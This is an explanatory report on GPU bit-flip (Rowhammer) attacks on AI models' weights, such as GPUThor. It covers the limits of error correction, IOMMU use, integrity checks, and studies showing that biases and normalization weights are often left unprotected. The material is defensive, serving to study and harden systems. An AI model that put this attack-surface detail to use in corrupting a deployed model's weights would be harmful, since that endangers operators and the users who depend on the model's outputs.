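In the GPUThor study, the researchers could turn on error correction for only one of the four cards, the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that didn't offer the option. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly says the takeover worked on all four with error correction on. The researchers found no bit flips in the HBM they tested, the type of memory in data-centre cards such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. The evidence therefore applies mainly to workstation cards, which a small company might use to run a compressed model.

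Error correction is still worth using, though it uses 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, repeats Nvidia's advice to combine it with the IOMMU and to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. Updating the driver doesn't fully solve the problem. OSG gives priority to machines where several people can run their own programs, because the attacker has to run a program on the card.

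Integrity checks compare the weights in memory with a known good copy. They can detect corruption only in the parts they cover, and they can't prevent it. Abumandour and colleagues note that most published defences protect only the rounded weights, leaving the biases and normalization weights exposed. An operator could check those often with little computation, because in an 8-bit model with 3.2 billion weights, everything outside the rounded weights comes to at most about 1.4 MB.

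Limiting extreme values inside the network was not a substitute for such checks. One defence that does this did not change the success rate of Abumandour and colleagues' attack on any of the six classifiers.

Researchers ran all of these bit-flip attacks in their own tests, and none of the studies reports a real victim. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security firm Kaspersky, calls this kind of attack "largely theoretical". But it may soon require less expertise, because Lin, Qu and colleagues planned to publish their attack code on 15 November 2026.
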